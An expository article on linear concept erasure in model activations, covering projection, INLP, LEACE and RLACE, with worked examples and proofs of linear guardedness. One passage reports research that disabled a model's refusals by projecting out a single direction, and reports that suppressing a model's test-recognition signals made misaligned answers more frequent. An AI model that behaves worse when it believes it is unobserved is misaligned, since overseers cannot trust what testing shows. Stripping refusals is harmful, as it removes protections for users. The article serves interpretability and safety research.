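# What remains after a concept direction is projected out of model activations

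## What does it mean to project a concept direction out of activations?

Concept erasure means editing a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each input, so that they no longer carry information about a chosen property, such as the gender of the person a text describes. The simplest method is linear projection. Researchers find a direction in the space of activations along which the property varies, and they set every input's component along that direction to zero. This takes one line of arithmetic, but its effect is harder to describe because a property can become undetectable with one kind of measurement, remain detectable with another, and still affect what the model writes.

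### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called an activation. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), a study of concept erasure, used activations of 768 to 5,376 numbers.

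In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the activations of other tokens, in most chatbots only the preceding ones. A small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's activation by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector. In the simplified form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives, which leaves out some rescaling steps,

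new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and later papers credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each part only adds to the sum, so its output can influence any later part of the network, not just the next layer, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. A model can therefore hold the same fact in many places, and an edit changes only some of them.

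### Labels and probes

To look for a concept, researchers need examples labeled for it. Bias in Bios, a standard dataset, consists of short biographies, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still uses it to test whether an edit can erase gender and keep profession.

The researchers run the texts through the model, save the activations at some layer, and train a probe, which is a classifier that predicts the label from the activation alone. A linear probe computes a score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation x plus a constant, and predicts one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Its boundary between the two labels is flat. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can have a curved boundary, so it can detect patterns that no single weighted sum captures,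 such as two numbers being both large or both small.

### Two ways to find the direction

The first way is to average the activations for each label and subtract one average from the other. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the activations averaged (1, 1) for biographies of men and (4, 5) for biographies of women. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a vector of length one, v = (0.6, 0.8).

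Another candidate is the weight vector w of a trained linear probe. It often points in a different direction from the difference of averages, for reasons Marks and Tegmark (2023) explained in *The Geometry of Truth*. The difference of averages ignores how widely the activations scatter around each average. Logistic regression, the usual method for training a linear probe, tilts the weights away from directions where an unrelated feature makes the activations noisy. Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data and the same scatter in both classes, the probe's weights point along Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the scatter. In the example, if the second number has four times the variance of the first within each gender and the two vary independently, the weights point along (3, 1) instead of (3, 4), about 35 degrees away.

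The difference of averages and the logistic regression direction can both predict the label well, but they can differ greatly in how much they affect the model's output. Marks and Tegmark took directions for truth from statements about cities, then shifted activations along them while the model judged statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of averages scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The difference of averages does not always have the larger effect. In the larger 70B model, it scored about the same as logistic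 regression for turning false into true (0.58 against 0.55) and lower for turning true into false (0.89 against 0.99). Still, good prediction is weak evidence that a model uses a direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe relies heavily on it even though changing its value barely moves the network's output.

### The edit itself

Given a direction v of length one, the projection replaces each activation x with

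x′ = x − (x·v)v.

The dot product x·v measures how far x extends along v, and the formula subtracts that much of v from x. Suppose a woman's biography has activation (5, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 3 + 4 = 7, and 7v is (4.2, 5.6), so the edited activation is (0.8, −0.6). A man's biography at (2, 1) has dot product 2 and also becomes (0.8, −0.6). The two activations differed only along v, so they are indistinguishable after the edit. Another man's biography, at (1, 3), becomes (−0.8, 0.6). It also differed from the other two perpendicular to v, and that difference remains.

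Many versions set the component to its average over the dataset instead of to zero, which keeps the edited activations closer to the values later layers normally receive. Either way, the component is the same for every input, so it gives a probe no information about the concept.

In two dimensions, the edit leaves a single line of possible values. In an activation of 5,376 numbers, it leaves 5,375 dimensions intact, and any of them may still hold traces of the concept. The result also depends on which direction is projected out. After projecting out the probe's direction (3, 1), the class averages still differ by (−0.9, 2.7), so a new linear probe can still find a difference. INLP (iterative nullspace projection) therefore trains a probe, projects out its direction and repeats, while LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) computes one edit from the averages and covariances.

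### What "removed" can mean

In its weakest sense, "removed" means that no linear probe can predict the concept's label better than a constant guess. The test has to use a new probe trained on the edited activations, because one trained on the original activations may fail for trivial reasons. If an edit shrinks the component along v to a tenth of its size, a new probe can multiply the corresponding weight by ten with no loss of accuracy. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves this for a family of soft filters, which shrink directions without deleting them.

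Projection can pass this test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an experiment on representations of correctness in five language models, scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Removing a single learned direction lowered the scores from 0.77–0.94 to close to 0.5, the level of random guessing, in all five models. INLP was less effective on the same models, leaving scores of 0.58 to 0.75 after 32 rounds.

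A much stronger sense of removal is that no probe of any kind can read the concept. Mutual information measures how much seeing the activation reduces an observer's uncertainty about the label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) writes it as I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R), where T is the label, R is the activation and H is entropy, or uncertainty. If half the biographies describe women, the uncertainty about gender is one bit, so an activation that reveals the gender carries one bit of mutual information and one that leaves the odds at 50:50 carries none. The paper also shows that a trained probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information. A probe's success on new data is evidence that the information is there, but if it fails, a better probe might still succeed.

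Zero mutual information is a very demanding standard. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for practically any setting of a standard model's weights, two different prompts give different activations at their last token. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same activation. So if a text determines the label, its last activation does too, at least in principle. To reach zero, an edit would have to merge the activations of differently labelled texts so that each edited vector was equally typical of both labels. Projection merges two activations only if they differ by an exact multiple of v, as (5, 5) and (2, 1) do, which would be a coincidence among vectors with thousands of numbers.

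Information can be present but of no practical use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says the difficulty of recovering a prompt lies in computing it efficiently. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of that name, raises the extreme case of a label stored as if encrypted. In practice, researchers therefore train the strongest probes they can and report how well the probes perform.

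In the remaining sense, a concept is removed when the model no longer acts on it. Whether a probe can read a concept is weak evidence of whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, an older Google model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on its last layer could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Projecting that information out left BERT's accuracy at predicting words at 94%. The model may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, but it did not need them in the last one. Removing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions (264) lowered it only to 90%. The random control is needed because deleting a third of an activation does harm whatever the deleted part contained.

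*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) shows the same gap between prediction and effect in newer models that flip their answers. In the small model Qwen-1.5B, a direction predicted the label clearly better than chance, with a score of 0.632, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. Where the score was 0.778, removal cut the flips by 4.8 percentage points.

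### Why an empty activation does not make an ignorant model

If an edit brought the mutual information to zero for one activation, nothing the model computes from that activation alone could depend on the concept. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing can lose information about a label but cannot create it.

But a model computes its output from many activations. Suppose a text begins "Maria finished the shift", and the edit removes the gender direction from the activation at the token "Maria" at layer 10. In layers 1 to 9, attention has already copied information from "Maria" into the activations of the words that follow, and the edit doesn't change those copies. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains that attention heads can recover information many layers after it entered the stream at another token. A later layer may therefore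 bring the gender back.

Editing every token at layer 10 closes that route but still guarantees nothing if the edit treats each token separately. Suppose one token's activation records a coin flip, and another's records the same result for women and the opposite result for men. Neither activation reveals gender by itself, but an attention head can recover it by comparing the two. The guarantee holds only if all the activations used in later computation, taken together, carry no information about the concept.

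If the edit only prevents linear probes from detecting the concept, it does not guarantee that the concept is absent even from a single activation. MLPs and attention are nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe cannot detect.

### Why researchers do it

An early motive for erasing concepts was fairness. For example, a company that sorts job applications by machine may want its classifier to ignore gender. *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's activations for the biographies and tested a classifier that predicted profession. For each profession, it measured the gap between how often the classifier correctly identified women and how often it correctly identified men, then averaged the gaps. Erasure reduced the average gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the classifier on the edited activations brought the gap back up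 to 0.158. Erasure makes the average activations for men and women equal overall, but they can still differ within a profession, such as among surgeons.

Researchers also remove a concept to test whether a model relies on it, as Elazar and colleagues did. They then check whether the model's output changes. An unchanged output proves little if the concept is still there in another form, because the model may still be using it. A changed output may instead be due to other information that the edit destroyed, which researchers call collateral damage.

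Safety researchers have the most ambitious hopes for projection. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues stopped a model from refusing requests by projecting a single direction out of its weights, with minimal damage to its general abilities. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) builds on that finding. If one projection can switch off refusal, others might switch off deception or delete hazardous knowledge. Developers also use related edits in testing. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic suppressed internal signs that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a test, and misaligned answers sometimes became more frequent. They used steering, which adds a vector to the activations instead of projecting one out. Anthropic inhibited such representations again when it assessed a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

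All of these uses depend on how much of the concept remains after researchers project its direction out of a model's activations, and whether the model still acts on what remains. The concept may survive in curved patterns that linear probes miss, in directions that the edit did not touch, or in later layers that rebuild it. A fairness audit may need only the weakest kind of removal, provided that only a linear classifier ever uses the edited activations. A claim that a model can no longer deceive requires that the model not act on the concept even in situations that nobody has tested.

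## What does the projection guarantee against linear probes?

If a single projection removes the right direction, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. For a concept with two labels, the right direction is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Removing the weight vector of a trained probe instead usually leaves part of the concept behind.

### Four ways to state one condition

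To train a probe, researchers choose a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is, and adjust the weights to make the average loss as low as possible. Logistic regression and support vector machines, the usual linear probes, both use a convex loss, which means the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of the losses at those scores.

Activations are linearly guarded if no linear predictor, scored by any convex loss, beats the best constant guess of the concept label. *LEACE* proved that this is equivalent to each of three conditions that are easier to check:

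- Every class has the same average activation.
- Every number in the activation has zero covariance with the label.
- Every linear score has the same average in every class, a property called statistical parity.

These three are close to restatements of each other. If the label z is 0 or 1, a share p of the examples has label 1, and the class averages are μ₁ and μ₀, then

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

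which is zero exactly when the averages are equal. The average of a score w·x + b over a class is w·μ + b, so equal averages also give equal average scores. The reverse holds too, because one possible linear score simply reads off a single number of the activation.

It takes more work to show that equal averages defeat every linear probe. Take any probe with score w·x + b, and write ℓ(score, z) for its loss. Within class z the average score is w·μ_z + b. Jensen's inequality, which is the convexity property applied to averages, then gives

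average of ℓ(w·x + b, z) over class z ≥ ℓ(w·μ_z + b, z).

The probe would do at least as well if we replaced each activation with the average of its class. If the class averages are all the same vector μ, this replacement makes every activation identical, so the probe makes a constant guess, with score w·μ + b. So for any w and b, some constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

The converse also holds. For logistic regression, the best constant guess predicts probability p for every example. At that guess, the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(x, z). If the covariance isn't zero, moving the weights slightly in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the probe beats the constant guess. *LEACE* gives the proof for any number of classes.

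The theorem applies to a probe's loss, not its accuracy. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), which introduced INLP, defined guarding by accuracy, requiring that no linear classifier beat the majority guess. Equal averages do not ensure this. Suppose one number is −1, −1 and 2 in three men's biographies and 1, 1 and −2 in three women's. Both groups average zero, yet the rule "positive means woman" gets four of the six right, while guessing the same group every time gets three. Logistic regression would still settle on a weight of zero, because following that rule would add more loss on the two outlying values than it removed on the other four. Researchers usually train probes on a convex loss, so the theorem covers those probes, but it does not cover every linear rule that could be written by hand.

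### What the edit has to delete

Suppose the edit is affine, meaning that it multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector b. The constant has no effect on covariance, so

Cov(Px + b, z) = P Cov(x, z).

The edited activations are linearly guarded exactly when P Cov(x, z) = 0, which means that the null space of P contains Cov(x, z). With more than two labels, each label has its own column in the cross-covariance matrix, and the null space has to contain every column.

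For two labels, the only requirement is that P send μ₁ − μ₀ to zero. For k labels, the columns span at most k − 1 directions. *LEACE* removed 17 directions from BERT's activations to erase 18 parts of speech. INLP removed 360 of the 768 directions in 20 rounds, and a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common label.

The condition specifies what P must delete but not where the edited activations should end up, so many edits satisfy it, and they do different amounts of damage.

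### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Within each class, both numbers are Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Only the average of x₁ differs between the classes, so x₂ by itself gives no information about the class.

A probe that uses x₁ alone is right 84% of the time. The best linear probe uses the score x₁ − 0.8x₂. Since x₂ shares most of its noise with x₁, subtracting 0.8x₂ cancels much of the noise in x₁. The score averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and its variance within a class is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. Each average is therefore 1.67 standard deviations from the boundary at zero, which gives an accuracy of 95%.

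Projecting out the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), leaves only the component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, 1). A new probe can therefore use the score 0.8x₁ + x₂, which averages 0.8 in one class and −0.8 in the other, with a variance of 0.64 + 1 + 1.28 = 2.92. The averages are 0.47 standard deviations from the boundary, so the new probe is right 68% of the time. The leakage, which is a freshly trained probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the majority class, is 18 percentage points.

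Projecting out the difference between the class averages, (2, 0), instead sets x₁ to zero. That leaves only x₂, which has the same distribution in both classes, so every probe's accuracy drops to 50%.

LEACE also reduces probe accuracy to 50%, but it maps (x₁, x₂) to (0.8x₂, x₂), replacing x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂. This prediction contains no information about the class because x₂ contains none. The edited activation stays closer to the original.

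| Edit | (x₁, x₂) becomes | Best linear probe afterwards | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 95% | 0 |
| Project out the probe's direction | (0.39x₁ + 0.49x₂, 0.49x₁ + 0.61x₂) | 68% | 0.83 |
| Project out the difference of averages | (0, x₂) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 50% | 1.36 |

The probe puts a weight of −0.8 on a number that by itself is unrelated to the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) made the general point that trained probes give some weight to other features, even in a setup built to favour learning only the concept's own features. Projecting out such a probe's direction therefore removes some information unrelated to the concept and leaves some of the concept in place.

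### How LEACE makes the smallest edit

An ordinary projection is orthogonal, so it moves each activation at a right angle onto the set of allowed values. In the example, it moves each point horizontally onto the vertical axis. LEACE also moves points horizontally, as the null-space condition requires, but onto the sloping line x₁ = 0.8x₂. It is an oblique projection because the movement is not at a right angle to the line. Since x₁ and x₂ vary together, most points already lie nearer to the sloping line than to the axis.

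The general recipe has three steps. Whitening multiplies the activations by a matrix W that gives them variance 1 in every direction and removes all correlations. In the whitened space, LEACE makes an ordinary orthogonal projection that removes the difference of averages. Then it undoes the whitening. As a formula,

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − m),

where m is the average activation, Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened concept directions, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

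In the example, all the activations together have variances 2 and 1 and covariance 0.8. The variance of x₁ is 2 because the gap between the classes adds 1 to the variance within them. Whitening moves the point (2, 1) to about (1.31, 0.58), and the difference between the class averages then points along (0.94, −0.35). Removing the point's component in that direction leaves (0.35, 0.94). Reversing the whitening gives (0.8, 1), the same result as the short formula (0.8x₂, x₂).

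For a concept with two labels, and activations that vary in every direction, the recipe reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [w·(x − m)] / (w·δ),

where δ is the difference of averages and w = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ now the covariance of all the activations together. This w points the same way as the weights of the best linear probe in the example. So the probe's direction does have a use: LEACE measures with the probe's weights and deletes along the difference of averages. INLP uses the probe's weights for both.

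*LEACE* proved that its edit has the smallest average squared change of any affine edit that achieves linear guardedness, even if some dimensions count for more than others. Keeping the change small matters mainly when something downstream stays fixed, such as the later layers of a language model. It makes little difference to a linear classifier retrained after the edit, since (0, x₂) and (0.8x₂, x₂) contain the same information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared LEACE with SPLINCE, which deletes the same direction but also preserves the covariance with a chosen task. For linear classifiers retrained on chest X-ray data, AUC differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

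Oblique projections have a drawback too. LEACE can make a vector longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. For example, it turns (0, 1) into (0.8, 1), which is 28% longer. When *LEACE* applied the edit at every layer of some models, the activations at particular layers grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. *LEACE* fixed this by blending the oblique projection with an orthogonal one whenever the total variance would otherwise grow. The blend is still linearly guarded because both projections send δ to zero, and so does any weighted average of them.

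### Why INLP needs so many rounds

INLP trains a linear probe, projects out the direction it finds, and repeats until new probes do no better than always guessing the most common class. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe word vectors, which predate today's language models. A linear probe initially told male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy, but after 35 rounds accuracy fell to 49.3%.

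INLP achieves linear guardedness only when the difference of averages is a linear combination of the directions it has removed, by the null-space condition. Each round removes a direction tilted away from that difference. In the two-number example, 62% of the length of the difference survives the first round. The second round removes the only direction left, so every activation becomes (0, 0). This erases the concept, but it also erases x₂, which a single projection along the difference of averages would have kept. In an activation with hundreds or thousands of numbers, the removed directions can tilt away from the difference in many more ways, and the process can go on for dozens of rounds.

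Correlated noise is one cause of the tilt. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) identified another in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. A support vector machine is fitted to leave the widest gap between two classes, so only the points nearest the gap determine the direction of the boundary, even though most of the data lies deeper inside each class. The projection closes the gap, but if the bulk of each class lies off to one side, another boundary still separates most of the points.

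Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed mean projection as an alternative to INLP. It removes the difference between the class averages in one step. On the GloVe vectors, this reduced the accuracy of a two-class gender probe to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.5%. Mean projection also disturbed the rest of the space much less, changing 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, compared with 43 for INLP. Because outliers can distort an average, they also proposed using the Tukey median, a many-dimensional version of the median. This limits how accurate any linear classifier can be after the projection, but finding the exact Tukey median takes too much computation for vectors of 300 numbers, so they recommend the mean in practice.

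INLP improves the match between GloVe vectors and human judgements of word similarity more than mean projection does, but this is because it removes more dimensions, not because it removes subtler traces of gender. The correlation between vector distances and human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489 after 35 rounds of INLP, and only to 0.385 after mean projection. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed mean projection with 34 projections along random directions, the correlation rose to 0.478 on average, and INLP's result fell within the range of the random runs.

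This collateral damage can change what researchers conclude about a model. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the kind of test that Elazar and colleagues ran on BERT, again with random projections as the control. In two of three cases, the random projections hurt performance on the model's main task more than INLP did, so the comparison gave no sign that the erased property mattered for the task. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE. When the researchers gave the model the erased property explicitly, performance also recovered better after those two edits than after INLP. The paper recommends starting with mean projection because it takes less computation than LEACE and gives very similar results.

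The later theorem shows that, with two labels, removing one direction is always enough to achieve linear guardedness on the data used to find that direction. This undercuts the conclusion in *Null It Out*, based on its many INLP rounds, that dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions span the gender subspace. The number of rounds depends on how far each probe's direction tilts away from the difference of averages, so it is a poor measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies. The same caution applies to counts of deception directions.

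### Many directions separate the classes, but one removal disables them all

Even so, many directions in a single layer can separate the same two classes. For example, an activation might have 100 numbers with independent noise of variance 1, where each number averages 0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other. A probe that uses one number is 58% accurate, and a probe that adds up all 100 is 98% accurate. If we split the numbers into four groups of 25 and train a probe on each group, the four weight vectors are perpendicular to each other, and each probe is 84% accurate.

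If a researcher finds only the first of these four directions and projects it out, a new probe can still reach 96% by adding up the other 75 numbers. This is because all four probes rely on the same vector, the difference of averages, whose 100 entries are all 0.4. The 96% therefore doesn't mean that the edit hardly touched the concept, or that the layer stores several independent copies of it. Projecting out the difference of averages makes the class averages equal in all 100 numbers, so every linear probe, including these four, drops to 50%.

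Ravfogel went on to replace INLP's repeated rounds with a contest, in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022). The method, RLACE, trains a linear predictor and a projection against each other. The predictor's weights θ change to lower the loss ℓ, and the projection P changes to raise it:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(zₙ, θ·Pxₙ).

The projection is allowed to remove only a fixed number of directions, often just one. The set of such projections is hard to search because a weighted average of two projections is generally not a projection. RLACE therefore searches over these averages as well, as *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) explains, then converts the result to a projection.

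Fabien Roger compared the two approaches on gender in GPT-2, using one direction for each and editing the activations between layers 23 and 24 of 48. Before the edit, a linear probe could tell sentences about men from sentences about women with about 95% accuracy. After Roger projected out that probe's direction, a new probe still reached 90%, and the model's output barely changed. Projecting out RLACE's direction instead lowered the accuracy to about 50%. It also changed the text much more, and the edited model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have fitted better. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6.

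Roger asked readers for an explanation. One pointed out that when a flat boundary separates two classes almost perfectly, many others do too, and a few borderline examples determine which one training finds. Ravfogel replied that the RLACE work had begun as an attempt to prove INLP optimal. That turned out to be false for classification, though it is true for some other objectives. For example, the direction that explains the most variance is also the one whose removal reduces explained variance the most. Ravfogel added that INLP has to remove many directions even to make probes fail on the training examples, so a failure to generalise to new data could not be the cause. Roger later found the explanation by Haghighatkhah and colleagues satisfying.

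The LEACE theorem further explains this result by showing that an orthogonal projection that deletes one direction can raise the logistic loss to that of a constant guess only if the direction is the difference between the class averages. RLACE's minimax game therefore has an exact solution that anyone can compute by subtracting one average from the other. *LEACE* also compares the methods on erasing gender from BERT's activations. The LEACE method achieved perfect erasure and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE and INLP. RLACE came close to perfect erasure, but INLP did not.

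Fabien Roger continued with GPT-J, a larger open model, in work at the auditing organisation SaferAI. This time Roger tested whether a direction carried the information the model itself used, such as whether "her" or "his" should follow "She took". Roger swapped the component along the direction between paired sentences and checked whether the prediction changed with it. The directions of ordinary probes mostly failed. RLACE's direction worked relatively well, and it also worked on harder sentences and partly on French, although it was fitted only on simple English sentences. But repeated runs of RLACE gave different results. Roger also proposed a new method that searched directly for directions that pass the swap test, but lost enthusiasm for it because it did much worse on automatically generated data, where removing the difference of averages still worked reasonably well.

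### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem holds exactly for the distribution on which researchers compute the averages and covariances. In practice they use a finite sample, whose averages differ slightly from the true ones. He and colleagues measured the effect of this difference with four image models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as smiling. On the data used to fit LEACE, a new linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On photographs of other people, linear probes had AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554.

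If the concept is strong, the squared size of this remaining difference, measured in whitened space, is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples. In the simplest case, with two equally common classes and Gaussian noise, the best possible linear probe still reaches about 62% accuracy on new data after an edit fitted to 7,680 768-dimensional activations. With ten times as many examples, it reaches about 54%. Chance accuracy on the fitting data is no evidence that the edit works on other data, because a probe would score exactly at chance on the fitting data however small the sample was.

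Applying the edit to a different kind of text can do more harm than fitting it on a small sample. If researchers fit the edit on biographies and then apply it to court judgments, the difference between the average activations for each gender may point in another direction. The edit would then remove only the part of that difference along the old direction, and fitting it on more biographies would not help.

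The guarantee also covers only the layer at which researchers fitted the edit, because the class averages may differ again in the next layer. Each edit changes the activations that reach later layers, so researchers cannot fit every layer's edit on the original model and then apply them all at once. *LEACE* therefore fits the edits one at a time, from the first layer to the last.

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) explains that if a network keeps training after the projection is fixed, it can move private information into directions that the projection does not remove. Removing the old directions then no longer protects that information. The paper's method therefore refits the projection every five passes through the training data.

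Even on the fitting data, groups with equal overall averages can differ within a profession, as in the biographies test. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this in 2020, and He and colleagues proved that it is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women in a dataset are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. A linear score for profession averages 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, whatever their gender. Men then average 0.8 and women 0.2, which violates linear guardedness. The edit can make the averages equal by lowering every man's score by 0.6, but then male surgeons average 0.4 and female surgeons 1, so the score reveals gender among surgeons. As long as gender and profession are associated, no edit can keep the linear signal for profession and also prevent linear probes from detecting gender both overall and within each profession.

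The trade-off was large in the chest X-rays that He and colleagues studied. They used LEACE to erase the presence of a chest tube, a sign of past treatment, and then tested for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Nearly nine in ten images that showed a tube also showed a pneumothorax. After the edit, a linear probe's AUC for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among images with the same diagnosis, a linear probe could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.606, down from 0.822. A variant of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis gave up the overall guarantee but kept the AUC for pneumothorax at 0.865, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis (0.624).

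The guarantee applies only to linear probes. If a number is always 0 in one class and equally often −1 or 1 in the other, both classes average 0, but a probe with a curved boundary can still separate them perfectly. *LEACE* notes that when a linear classifier uses the edited activations to choose among several classes, a second classifier trained on its output probabilities can sometimes recover the erased concept, because turning scores into probabilities is nonlinear. On the CelebA photographs, linear probes were close to chance after LEACE, but small neural networks trained on the same edited data detected the erased attributes with an AUC of 0.863 to 0.903.

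## What does the regression theorem behind "controlling for" a variable promise?

An edit achieves linear guardedness when it leaves the activations with zero covariance with the concept label. Statisticians have used the same condition for more than a century to "control for" a variable. An economist who relates wages to education while controlling for age is in effect relating wages to the part of education that age does not linearly predict. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem guarantees that this gives the same coefficient on education as regressing wages on both education and age. The theorem does not rule out information about age in the remaining part of education.

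### The theorem and a worked example

Suppose y = 2x + 3z and x = z + u, where z and u are independent and each has variance 1. Regressing y on x alone gives the slope Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Substituting for x gives y = 5z + 2u, so the covariance is 5 + 2 = 7. The variance of x is 2, so the slope is 3.5.

The true coefficient on x is 2. The other 1.5 comes from z, which tends to be high when x is high. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

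One remedy is to put both x and z in the regression, which gives coefficients of 2 on x and 3 on z. Another is to regress x on z first, keep the residual (the part of x that z does not linearly predict), and regress y on that. Here the residual is u, and the slope is Cov(u, y)/Var(u) = 2. By the theorem, the two remedies always give the same coefficient on x.

The proof is short. Write the full regression as y = βx + γz + e. Least squares makes the error e uncorrelated with both x and z. Let r = x − λz be the residual of x, where λ = Cov(x, z)/Var(z), so that r is uncorrelated with z. Taking the covariance of each term with r gives

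Cov(y, r) = β Cov(x, r) + γ Cov(z, r) + Cov(e, r).

The term with γ is zero because r is uncorrelated with z. The last term is zero because r is a combination of x and z. Since x = r + λz, the covariance of x with r is just Var(r). So β = Cov(y, r)/Var(r), which is the slope from regressing y on r alone. Dividing by Var(r) requires r to vary, so x can't be an exact linear function of z. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives both this population version and one for finite samples.

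*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that residualising x is essential, while residualising y is optional. Removing z from y alone leaves 2u, and regressing that on the original x gives a slope of 1. Removing z from both variables gives a slope of 2 again and also reproduces the errors of the full regression, which residualising x alone does not.

The statistician George Udny Yule proved the theorem in 1907, but economists credit Frisch and Waugh (1933) and Lovell (1963). *The Yule-Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem* (Basu, 2023) adds his name to theirs. According to *George Udny Yule and the Interpretation of Regression Betas* (Corielli, 2025), Yule had been studying how poor relief affected pauperism, a subject where no theory gave the coefficients a meaning the way the laws of planetary motion did in astronomy. He needed eleven years, from 1896 to 1907, to turn a loose idea of keeping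 other things constant into a precise definition.

Researchers still describe the coefficient as the effect of x "holding z constant". *Linear Model and Extensions* warns against taking this literally, because the theorem is pure algebra and does not involve fixing z at any value. Suppose z has a normal distribution with mean 0, x = z² + u, and y = 2x + 3z². Then z has no linear relationship with x, so regressing x on z removes nothing, and the coefficient on x after "controlling for" z is 4 instead of 2.

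### Oracle LEACE applies the regression to activations

A researcher can apply the same step to a language model by regressing each number in the activation on the concept label and keeping the residuals. The residuals have zero covariance with the label, so they are linearly guarded. With two labels, the regression predicts the average of each class, so taking residuals means subtracting its class average from every activation.

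EleutherAI, a research group that helped develop LEACE, derived nearly the same edit under the name Oracle LEACE:

x′ = x − Σxz Σzz⁺ (z − E[z]).

Here Σxz is the covariance of the activation with the label, Σzz is the covariance matrix of the label, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. The formula gives the ordinary least-squares residual plus a constant that keeps the overall average unchanged. If the two labels are equally common, the edit moves each class halfway towards the other's average.

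Oracle LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any edit that brings the covariance to zero. In the earlier example with class averages (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it subtracts 1 from x₁ in one class and adds 1 in the other. The average squared change is 1, compared with 1.36 for LEACE and 2 for projecting out the difference of averages.

It can do better because it uses the label of every example it edits. Suppose a researcher stacks n activations of d numbers each into a table X, with one row per example. Confound regression computes (I − H)X, where H is an n × n matrix built from the examples' labels. A projection computes XPᵀ, where P is a d × d matrix that the researcher fits once. P combines the numbers within a row, so it works on a new row that has no label, whereas H combines different rows and has no entry for a new example. Oracle LEACE therefore can't be used as a safeguard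 on a deployed chatbot, because the chatbot's activations do not arrive labelled "honest" or "deceptive".

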